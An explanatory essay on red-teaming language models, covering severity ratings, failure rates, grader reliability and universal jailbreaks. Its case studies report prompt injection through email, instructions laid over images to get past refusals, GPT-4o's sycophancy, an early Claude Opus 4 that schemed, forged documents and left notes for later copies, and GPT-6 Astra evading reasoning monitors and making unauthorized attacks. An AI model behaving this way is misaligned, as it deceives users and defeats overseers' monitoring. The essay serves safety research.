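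AIVSS also has no way to rate harmful content. If someone entered a CVSS score of 0 for the nerve agent instructions, the AIVSS score for an AI agent with an *F* of 6.5 would be 6.3. A rude limerick entered the same way would get the same score, because the score would depend only on the AI agent and not on the text.

### Why harmful content was harder to rate

Computer systems contain rules about who may read or change what. When an outsider reads an employee's mail, the analyst can identify the permission the attacker lacked and the person harmed. Companies had also classified their data, for example as "public" or "highly confidential", long before they used language models, and Microsoft could reuse those classes in its AI ratings. A model's answer breaks no comparable rule, and its harm depends on what the reader does next. For example, the same paragraph about a poison may help a doctor,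 a novelist or a murderer.

Both kinds of rating depend on what the attacker gains. FIRST tells analysts to count only the additional access that a flaw provides, so the ability to read a file doesn't count if the attacker could already read it. Analysts can check this by looking at the attacker's permissions. To do the same for a model's nerve agent instructions, they would have to know what the attacker could have learned from a library, a search engine or another model, and whether the steps missing from those sources were the difficult ones. This assessment requires a chemist, and chemists may disagree about it.

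A single scale for content would also have to compare harms that have little in common. An organization can compare losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability by the damage each does to its own work. With harmful content, the people at risk are mostly outside the company and may never learn that the model helped. There is no agreed way to decide how many abusive messages are as bad as a small increase in the chance of a chemical attack. AI developers began to propose severity scales for jailbreaks in 2026. One of these, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), avoids much of this difficulty by covering only help with cyberattacks.

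## Documenting a model failure that does not always recur

A severity rating has little use until people agree that the failure happens. A language model may answer a question safely and correctly nine times and dangerously the tenth, so a red team has to report how often a failure occurs as well as how to produce it. The first large red-teaming exercises mostly counted attacks, and organizers began asking for better evidence a few years later.

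### From counting attacks to judging reports

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 people hired online to get Anthropic's models to behave badly. Each attempt was a short conversation in which the participant saw two possible answers at every turn and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances per turn to catch a failure. After each conversation, participants rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

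Participants rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful. Roughly 50 people made 80% of the attempts, and some of them reused a template, changing only a word or two, because they were paid by the number of tasks they completed. Software testers had behaved similarly when managers counted the bugs they reported.

Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 transcripts. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. Kaner, Falk and Nguyen had also found that people agreed more about severity when they had fewer grades to choose from. Leaving out the attackers' ratings of their own work raised kappa to 0.55.

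In the next large exercise, a public one at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people held over 17,000 conversations with eight models, according to the organizers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). News accounts disagree about how many conversations succeeded. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports 2,702, or 15.5%. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives 2,702 as the number of submissions and reports that judges accepted only some of them, such as 76% of those about faulty maths. If ITPro Today is right, the success rate was below 15.5%. The rate would mean little in any case, because some companies entered research models with hardly any safety training and others entered whole products with extra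 safeguards.

In 2024 the organizers asked for reports instead. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants submitted 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A report had to show that the model contradicted its model card, and a panel judged whether the flaw was important and the evidence sufficient. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they contained one example of a known kind of failure and no evidence that it was systematic.

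To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants quickly produced many single jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying for those, so the event in effect paid people to do Kaner's follow-up testing. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single examples, and again when it stopped paying for single jailbreaks, but the $50 payments in between kept him going. He learned to collect better evidence and left with $2,350.

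Large counting exercises also continue. Gray Swan (2025) reports that 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) on 22 models succeeded in a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute. Singapore held its second multilingual challenge in 2026, according to IMDA, the government agency that published the results. Such totals help show which kinds of attack need attention, but a developer fixing one failure needs to know how often that failure occurs.

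### Why "steps to reproduce" becomes a rate

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely one. One different word early on can change everything after it, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. A tester can turn the temperature down to its minimum, which removes most of the variation, but then the tester isn't testing the product as customers use it.

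The lesson that "nonreproducible bugs are reproducible" may in principle hold for a model too, since a computer generates its random choices. But an outside tester can't set those choices, and usually neither can the person who receives the report. The tester can still claim that the model fails in a certain share of runs under stated conditions, and someone else can check that claim.

The conditions of a failure are difficult to state because the user's question is only part of the model's input. The company's system prompt comes first, and the software may add saved notes from earlier conversations or documents it has looked up. There may also be a classifier between the user and the model. At the 2024 DEF CON event, the organizers discovered while processing reports that they had connected OLMo's classifier more permissively than they intended. When the classifier detected a harmful request,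 the system prompted the model again with added instructions to refuse, but the model could still answer. Participants could not see this setting, and many of their reports were actually about it.

Companies also change models without telling anyone. A tester of the word processor could write "build 310", but an online assistant may keep its name while the model behind it changes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of online AI services often can't see the version, and that a failure may be impossible to reproduce once the company has fixed it. A triager who doesn't see the failure then can't tell whether it was absent by chance or because the model has changed. With ordinary software, too, developers often couldn't reproduce a bug, probably because an earlier change had fixed it.

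### What the report has to record

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 forms for reporting problems with AI systems, which ranged from seven to 53 fields. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, the location, and whether the user went through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

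The researchers also consulted 49 experts and found that people who file reports want short forms, while people who receive them want detail, a conflict Kaner would have recognized. The researchers' own form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The optional fields include statistics and a session identifier that lets the developer find its own record of the conversation.

Red teams inside companies have no common standard. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises and found that only three had led to published examples of harmful behaviour. They suggest questions for red teams to answer about every exercise, including which version of the model they tested and whether anyone could reproduce the work.

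The table combines these recommendations with what the statistics later in this section require.

| What to record | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, and the date | The company may have changed it since |
| How the tester reached the model, and from which country | Each product can add its own instructions and filters |
| Temperature, system prompt, files, tools and saved notes, as far as the tester knows them | All of them can change the failure rate |
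| Full transcripts of every run, including the good ones | A reader can check that the tester didn't pick out the failures |
| Number of attempts, and what counted as one | Seven failures could mean 7 in 10 or 7 in 10,000 |
| Who or what graded the answers, and by what rule | Different graders give different rates |

Testers are most likely to leave out the fourth item. At DEF CON in 2024, the software recorded every question and answer, so participants couldn't present only their successes. Spot checks still found several reports whose argument didn't match the data.

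### A wrong dose in 7 of 50 runs

This example, including the medicine, is invented. A clinic's website has an assistant that answers parents' questions. A tester asks how much Belorin to give a six-year-old who weighs 44 pounds and has a sore throat. The leaflet says 10 milligrams per kilogram, and 44 pounds is 20 kilograms, so the right answer is 200 mg. The assistant answers 440 mg, as if the child weighed 44 kilograms. When the tester asks again, it answers 200 mg.

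**Replicate.** The tester asks the same question in 50 new conversations. They have to be new, because a model reads its earlier answers before it writes the next one. Seven of the 50 answers are wrong, which is 14%. Another 50 runs would probably give a slightly different number, so she also works out a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. Wilson's formula works well for small samples:

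[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.14, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 26%. The tester can be fairly confident that the problem is real, but can't tell whether it affects one parent in fourteen or one in four.

If the true failure rate is 14%, each try has an 86% chance of going well, and a triager who tries the question five times has a 47% chance (0.86⁵) of seeing no failures. Even a conscientious triager would therefore mark the report "irreproducible" almost half the time. She needs 20 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 40 if the true rate is only 7%. The tester should put the number of tries needed in the report, because few people would guess it.

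**Isolate.** Each detail the tester removes from the question takes another 50 runs to check. Without the sore throat, the assistant gets 5 of 50 wrong, which is too close to 7 to show whether the sore throat matters. She leaves it in because she measured the 14% failure rate with that exact wording. When she gives the weight as 20 kilograms instead of in pounds, all 50 answers are right. If the unit made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 160 chance that all seven failures came from the questions in pounds, so the unit is very probably part of the cause.

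**Maximize.** A model failure can get worse by doing more harm or by happening more often. When the tester asks for a week's schedule, the wrong dose appears three times a day for seven days in 6 of 50 runs, which is a worse symptom of the same fault.

Looking for a wording that fails more often is riskier. Suppose she tries 20 different wordings, 50 times each, and all of them have a true failure rate of 14%. By luck alone, the worst will typically fail about 12 times in 50, or 24%. If she reports only that wording, she exaggerates the problem without writing anything false. She can correct this by running that wording again and reporting the new count, along with the number of wordings she tried.

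**Generalize.** The assistant makes the same mistake with three other medicines that parents dose by weight, giving 17 wrong answers in 150. Its previous version makes no mistakes in 50 runs, so the fault is probably new. These checks also help because the original figure came from 50 runs of one question, which parents will ask in hundreds of different ways.

**Externalize.** The clinic's records show about 600 questions a month about doses for children whose weight is given in pounds. At a 14% failure rate, that would mean 84 wrong answers a month, with the interval running from roughly 40 to 160. The tester doesn't know what 440 mg would do to a child of that size, so she asks the clinic's pharmacist.

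**Say it clearly and dispassionately.** The finished report reads:

> Version 4.2 of the clinic's website assistant gave a child's dose 2.2 times too high in 7 of 50 runs (14%, 95% interval 7% to 26%) when the weight was in pounds. We tested it from the UK on June 3, with default settings and no saved notes. The test is to ask, in each of at least 40 new conversations, how much Belorin to give a six-year-old who weighs 44 pounds and has a sore throat. The correct dose is 200 mg, and the wrong answers gave 440 mg. All 50 answers were correct when the weight was given as 20 kilograms, as were all 50 from version 4.1. Three other medicines show the same fault (17 of 150 runs). When the assistant writes a weekly schedule, the wrong dose appears at every meal (6 of 50 runs). The clinic's pharmacist checked every answer against the leaflets and says a child who took 440 mg would need to go to hospital.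 Parents ask about 600 questions of this kind a month. All transcripts are attached.

The developer changes the assistant, and the tester runs the question 50 more times without a failure. The fix almost certainly helped, because the old version would have completed 50 runs without a failure only about once in 1,900 attempts. But it may not have removed the fault, since a version with a 6% failure rate would still complete 50 clean runs about one time in 20. After *n* runs with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as approximately 3/*n*. The tester therefore needs 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

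Rates this low matter because so many people use these products. A 50-run test has a 99.5% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Over a million conversations in which it could occur, that fault would appear about 100 times. Nobody would mind if it were a slightly odd sentence, but if it were a dose that puts a child in hospital, the clinic would probably do better to have the assistant stop calculating doses and show the leaflet.

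### One attempt or the best of many

Parents who ask about a dose usually ask once. An attacker can keep trying, so for deliberate misuse the important figure is the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers define an attempt differently, however. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new attack's result was chosen from up to 392 answers per request, while the older attack's came from a single answer. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

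They also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and gave each one to an older Llama model 50 times, with no jailbreak. By the best-of-50 standard, 83% succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that much of the success credited to clever technique came from repetition. Both kinds of rate are legitimate, but a report has to state which one it gives, and a triager should be suspicious of any report that doesn't.

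### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The wrong dose was easy to grade because the leaflet contained the right one. Most findings take judgement to grade, and red teams with thousands of transcripts seldom have people read them all. Some search for refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a successful attack. Others use a classifier or give a general-purpose language model a rubric (a written set of grading rules).

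Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. The researchers then applied eight automated graders to the same answers from two Llama models. One researcher also read 1,040 of the answers and judged 48 of them harmful. The table shows how four of the graders did on those.

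| Grader | Harmful answers it caught, out of 48 | Other answers it also counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 13 | 45 | 58 |

These graders differ more than their totals suggest. OpenAI Moderation counted 58 answers, which isn't far from 48, but it was right about only 13 of them. It graded answers without the questions, and many of those it wrongly counted were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It also has no category for misinformation. Llama 2 looked weaker under HarmBench and Llama 3 looked weaker under OpenAI Moderation, while the human reader found hardly any difference between the two models.

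Simple percentages of agreement would be misleading here. A grader that called every answer harmless would agree with the human reader 95% of the time. Wan and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The grader that labels every answer "harmless" gets 0. OpenAI Moderation got 0.21, and the best grader, the language model GPT-4o with written criteria and a required yes-or-no answer, got 0.81. A different version of that grader scored answers from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

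A kappa of 0.81 is good, but it measures agreement with one person, who wrote the rule after a trial round. That person could tell whether a piece of code would work, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Ganguli and colleagues also weren't sure that their participants could judge instructions for making a bomb. A red team should have someone with the relevant knowledge grade a sample by hand, as the pharmacist did, and report how well the automated grader matched those grades.

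### Why success rates overstate harm

When real failures are rare, a grader's false alarms can easily outnumber them. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a grader will report on average:

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

*a* is the true rate of harmful answers, *t* is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will report 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. If the red team knows *t* and *f* from a sample graded by hand, it can estimate *a* as (measured rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). The team has to measure *t* and *f* separately for each model, because a grader may misread one model's style more than another's. In one of the researchers' examples, two models both fail 50%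 of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other.

Sometimes the request itself was harmless. One of the 160 requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without breaking any sensible policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's rules. They found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

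An answer can also comply with a harmful request and still do no harm. One of the Llama models responded to a request for fake news with a story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while HarmBench and the best GPT-4o grader treated it as a parody. Graders tend to confuse whether the model did what it was asked with whether the result could hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues separate these questions and weigh them differently depending on the request. For weapons or hacking, an answer with steps counts even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news has to be believable. The caution about weapons may be right, but it means that even their human count includes some answers that would be useless to a criminal.

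Even an accurate success rate treats all harmful answers as equal. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, try to correct this with three language models as graders. An answer counts as a success if at least two graders rate it harmful. A separate score weights low-severity answers at 1/3, medium at 2/3 and high at 1. The penalty shrinks if the answer contains a legal or ethical disclaimer or if fewer graders rate it harmful, and there is an extra deduction when the graders disagree.

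The severity weights are a clear improvement for anyone who has to choose which failures to fix. The rest of the scoring is more doubtful. A disclaimer doesn't make instructions for fraud any less useful to a fraudster. The score also combines how bad an answer is with how sure the graders are, like the "report confidence" adjustment that FIRST dropped from CVSS. A triager would do better with two numbers, the failure rate and the severity, and a note about any disagreement.

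### Universal jailbreaks

For a jailbreak, Kaner's "generalize" step means trying it on other requests. If it works for only one question, it may reflect an odd gap in the model's training, but if it works for nearly everything, an attacker can get past the safeguards once and then ask whatever they like.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a bounty to test classifiers meant to block help with weapons, and it required a universal jailbreak. Participants received a list of ten forbidden queries and had to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. Longpre and colleagues note that Anthropic's model safety bounty was by invitation only. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and none succeeded.

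A standard like this saves a great deal of triage because the company doesn't have to decide whether each odd answer matters. Participants also know exactly what they have to show. The standard is a weaker measure of severity, because a jailbreak that gets answers to only nine of the ten queries fails the test but could still be extremely dangerous.

Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a jailbreak works 80% of the time on each of ten queries. With one try per query, the attacker's chance of getting all ten answers is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With three tries per query, it is about 92%. Two red teams could therefore test the same jailbreak and disagree about whether it is universal, unless the rules say how many tries are allowed.

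The bounty result also covers only one version of the classifiers, which refused so many harmless questions that Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product. Anthropic built a new version and tested it with 10,000 automatically written jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% for the model without classifiers, and the new version refused only slightly more of ordinary users' questions than that model did.

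In February 2025, Anthropic put this version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it, this time with eight questions. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight, one of them using a universal jailbreak. The earlier 3,000 hours without a success had been good evidence about one set of classifiers and one group of people. Unlike the 50 clean runs of the medical assistant, they couldn't give an upper limit on the failure rate, because attackers learn from each attempt and the next group may include a more skilled attacker.

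## How findings became mitigations and release decisions

The tester of the clinic's assistant sent her report to a developer, who changed the assistant. At a large AI company, more people are usually involved. One team finds the failure, another may be able to fix it, and executives who may have seen neither the failure nor the fix decide whether to release the product. Since 2023, developers have published enough about their releases for outsiders to follow some findings from discovery to release decision.

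### Who finds, who fixes and who decides

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team records about an attack: the system under test, the "actor" (the person the testers are imitating, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user), the techniques used, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. In one example, the actor is a scammer who uses a prompt injection to make an assistant that summarizes email display a malicious link. The weakness is that models have trouble distinguishing their instructions from the text they are reading, and the impact depends on what the link does.

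A software tester would recognize most of this. The record includes the steps to reproduce the attack and its impact, which is what Kaner's students look for when they externalize a bug. Naming the actor is a useful addition, because Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse if an ordinary user gets it by accident than if an attacker works to extract it. The scheme has no separate entry for severity or for how often the attack works, although the team repeats attacks to estimate how likely a failure is.

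The red team only identifies risks, while product teams have the staff and money to reduce them. As with testers and programmers, this separation means the people looking for problems don't have to defend a schedule. But a product team may fix the example in the report without fixing the underlying weakness. Microsoft's testers found that a model that could read images usually refused dangerous requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over a picture. Blocking that picture would take minutes, but an attacker would make another. The red team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training, which takes much longer to fix.

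Such a diagnosis is often uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the team may not know why a model gave a harmful answer or which other prompts would produce one. Ordinary security flaws are usually easier to explain. One video product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, which let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

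Microsoft's red team also does some triage before testing. It starts from the harm a product could do and works back to possible attacks. A model gets more attention when it summarizes patient records than when it is used in a writing assistant. This is sensible, but a risk that the team rules out at this stage never becomes a finding, so nobody later in the process can disagree with the choice.

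For the most serious risks, senior executives usually decide whether to release a model. OpenAI has a policy called the Preparedness Framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. This resembles the division of responsibility between testers and managers that Kaner, Bach and Pettichord recommended.

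### What a developer can do about a finding

A programmer who accepts a bug report nearly always changes the code, but an AI developer has more options. The times in the table are rough because they vary by company and product.

| Response | Time needed | Main cost | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Computing, data and a new round of tests | Behaviour changes where nobody intended it |
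| Add or tighten a classifier | Hours to weeks | Extra computing on every request | Legitimate users get blocked |
| Change the product's instructions, tools or permissions | Minutes to weeks | Lost features or convenience | New instructions may have unexpected effects |
| Restrict access | Days or weeks | Lost sales and the work of checking customers | Honest people who can't prove their purpose lose out |
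| Monitor use | Weeks to set up | Computing, and staff to read the alerts | Less privacy, and harm may come before the alert |
| Delay the release | None | Lost revenue | Users keep an older model, which may be less safe |
| Accept the risk | None | Little at first | The harm continues, and the company knew about it |

To fix the email assistant that an outsider tricked into sending out confidential mail, the company could train the model to ignore instructions in messages, or add a classifier to look for them. It could also change the product so that no mail leaves the company until the employee presses a button. The button is a nuisance, but it offers some protection even if the model is deceived. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise companies to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output and may reveal any private information it has read. If they are right, retraining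 and classifiers will make this attack rarer, but the company will still need the button.

Some problems that testers find can't be fixed by changing the model. For example, researchers worked out the content of encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot by measuring the length of each piece of text as it crossed the network. The only remedy was to send the data more securely.

Findings about a model's behaviour are harder to close than ordinary bugs. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some sufficiently long prompt will get it to do so. They conclude that the practical aim is to make an attack require more resources than it is worth to the attacker. A triager who accepts this can't mark a jailbreak "fixed" as a programmer would a bug, and should instead record how much harder the attack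 has become.

### Testing a mitigation

Software fixes often fail, and developers have even more reason to doubt a fix to an AI model. A programmer who repairs a word processor's paste function can find out which parts of the program use it, but nobody can list all the answers that will change when a company retrains a model. Developers therefore need regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to check whether an old fault has returned or something that worked has broken.

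The testers should try the reported attack again, with variations, and then every jailbreak they have collected from earlier versions. Suppose there are 500 old jailbreaks and each still works 1% of the time. If the testers try each one once, about five will succeed, and if they repeat the test, it will probably be a different five. A rule that none may succeed would block almost every release. The testers can instead run each of the five another twenty times, which is usually enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 1% of the time from one that works 30% of the time.

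They also need to test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse asking how much of a drug would be fatal. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In an invented example, a company receives a million questions a day about computer security, 200 of them from attackers. Its classifier blocks 160 of the attackers' questions and 2,000 legitimate ones. A stricter setting blocks 190 and 20,000, which is 600 more legitimate questions for each additional attacker's question. The stricter setting is worthwhile only if letting through an attacker's question does, on average, more than 600 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. That might be true of questions about attacking a power grid, but not of questions about guessing the password to someone's music account.

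Microsoft put its small Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of red-teaming and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "break-fix cycle". They warn that a mitigation can introduce new risks and suggest that attacking and defending continually may work better than a single round of red-teaming.

### GPT-4, 2022–2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), an early example of a developer publishing its red team's findings with a major release, describes tests by more than 50 outside experts. It prints answers from an early version next to answers from the release version, which refused requests that the early version had helped with.

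OpenAI used the findings mainly to retrain the model. People rated its answers, and a copy of GPT-4 graded them against written rules. The grader rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and, as an early precaution against over-refusal, for not refusing requests known to be safe. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but described its mitigations as limited and, in some cases, brittle.

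The experts had no vote on the release, and OpenAI noted that taking part did not imply the experts' endorsement of its plans. It had also asked forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI companies, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the danger of a race. OpenAI published the prediction but released the model without the extra wait. This was a deferral in Kaner's sense, though more open than most. But OpenAI didn't publish a list of findings and their outcomes, so outsiders can't tell how many it fixed and how many it accepted.

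### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer, 2023–2024

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. It ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way past the model's safeguards, and Microsoft told him to take it to OpenAI. When he heard nothing, he posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, but took the letter down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. OpenAI replied publicly that it had investigated and that his technique did not get past its safeguards.

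On March 6, 2024, Jones wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. By then he had stronger evidence, because he had found that ordinary requests could produce disturbing pictures without any special technique. The words "car accident", for example, could produce sexualized images of women. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and to change the Android app's rating, which described it as suitable for everyone.

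The volume of feedback was probably one reason for the lack of action. CNBC, which reported Jones's letters, said the Copilot team was receiving more than 1,000 feedback messages a day, and Jones said colleagues had told him it was triaging only the most egregious. Ownership was also unclear, since one company had made the model and another had built the product. OpenAI may have been right about the first report. The second set of findings didn't depend on that dispute, yet it got no visible response until a journalist got involved. Two days later, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts in its story, but "car accident" still produced violent images. Microsoft had chosen the quickest option in the table, which fixed specific examples but left the underlying weakness in place.

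### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on the company's standard tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Some expert testers, who worked for the company and reported to the right people, said the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had no number to weigh against the favourable ones, and it released the update.

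The favourable evidence was weaker than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. An A/B test that measures whether users are pleased can't show that a model is trying too hard to please them, so the launch team was in effect counting the fault in the model's favour.

Like the first draft about the vanishing paragraph, the testers' report of "feels slightly off" also gave a manager little to act on. With another day, a tester could have asked both versions to assess fifty terrible business plans and counted how many each one praised. The testers don't deserve blame for this, because OpenAI had asked for their impressions and had not made follow-up testing part of the process.

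On Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. This gave testers something close to the power that *Lessons Learned in Software Testing* advises them to refuse. But management still makes the decision, and the new rule mainly prevents it from dismissing objections because they lack quantitative evidence.

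### An early Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, an organization that tests whether models deceive the people they work for. Apollo advised against releasing that version publicly or within the company. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4 System Card* (2025), the model schemed and deceived at high rates in Apollo's tests. It tried to write a self-spreading program, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

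Anthropic disputed part of the interpretation. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, and the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions of that kind. Anthropic traced this partly to a training dataset it had accidentally left out. It still called the behaviour a serious failure of alignment in that version. It retrained the model and released a later version on May 22.

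Based on its own tests, Anthropic expected the final model to deceive about as often as other companies' models. It did not publish a second assessment by Apollo. In Kaner's process, the tester who reported a bug also checks the repair. An outside evaluator who sees only an early version can't do this, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own evidence that the fault Apollo found had been fixed. Publishing Apollo's advice was still a considerable step, since a software company would rarely print a tester's recommendation against shipping.

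### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold, 2026

A dangerous capability is harder to fix than the unwanted behavior in the earlier cases, because the model is doing its work well and training the skill away may also make it less useful to honest programmers. Developers deal with such findings through thresholds, levels of ability defined in advance and linked to required safeguards.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

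On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached it. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws, during which Astra found two previously unknown ones. In tests led by experts, Astra took control of a computer by having a well-protected browser open a file.

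OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which AI agents running a hacking test broke into a third party's systems. The company then combined nearly every response in the table. It retrained the model, which refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also repeated the jailbreaks from earlier rounds, more closely monitored accounts it considered risky, and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

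OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists improvements over Sol and a known weakness that the company accepted. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down while it works, and Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said it went ahead because this happened mainly when testers asked for it, and because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. That is a reasonable argument for a deferral, but it meant the company was relying on monitoring, which it said took significant computing power, for a model it had found harder to monitor.

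The model's behaviour was also less certain than OpenAI's tests suggested. After the break-in, OpenAI built simulations that tempted a model to attack nearby systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol attacked in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But on September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its own simulations Astra made unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install.) The results are compatible because the scenarios differed. OpenAI had modelled its test on a known failure, so passing it was good evidence that the same failure hadn't returned, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

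Outside tests do support the Critical rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's report, shows success on hard challenges rising from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, although neither solved any in the top "elite" category. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder trial. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

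| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
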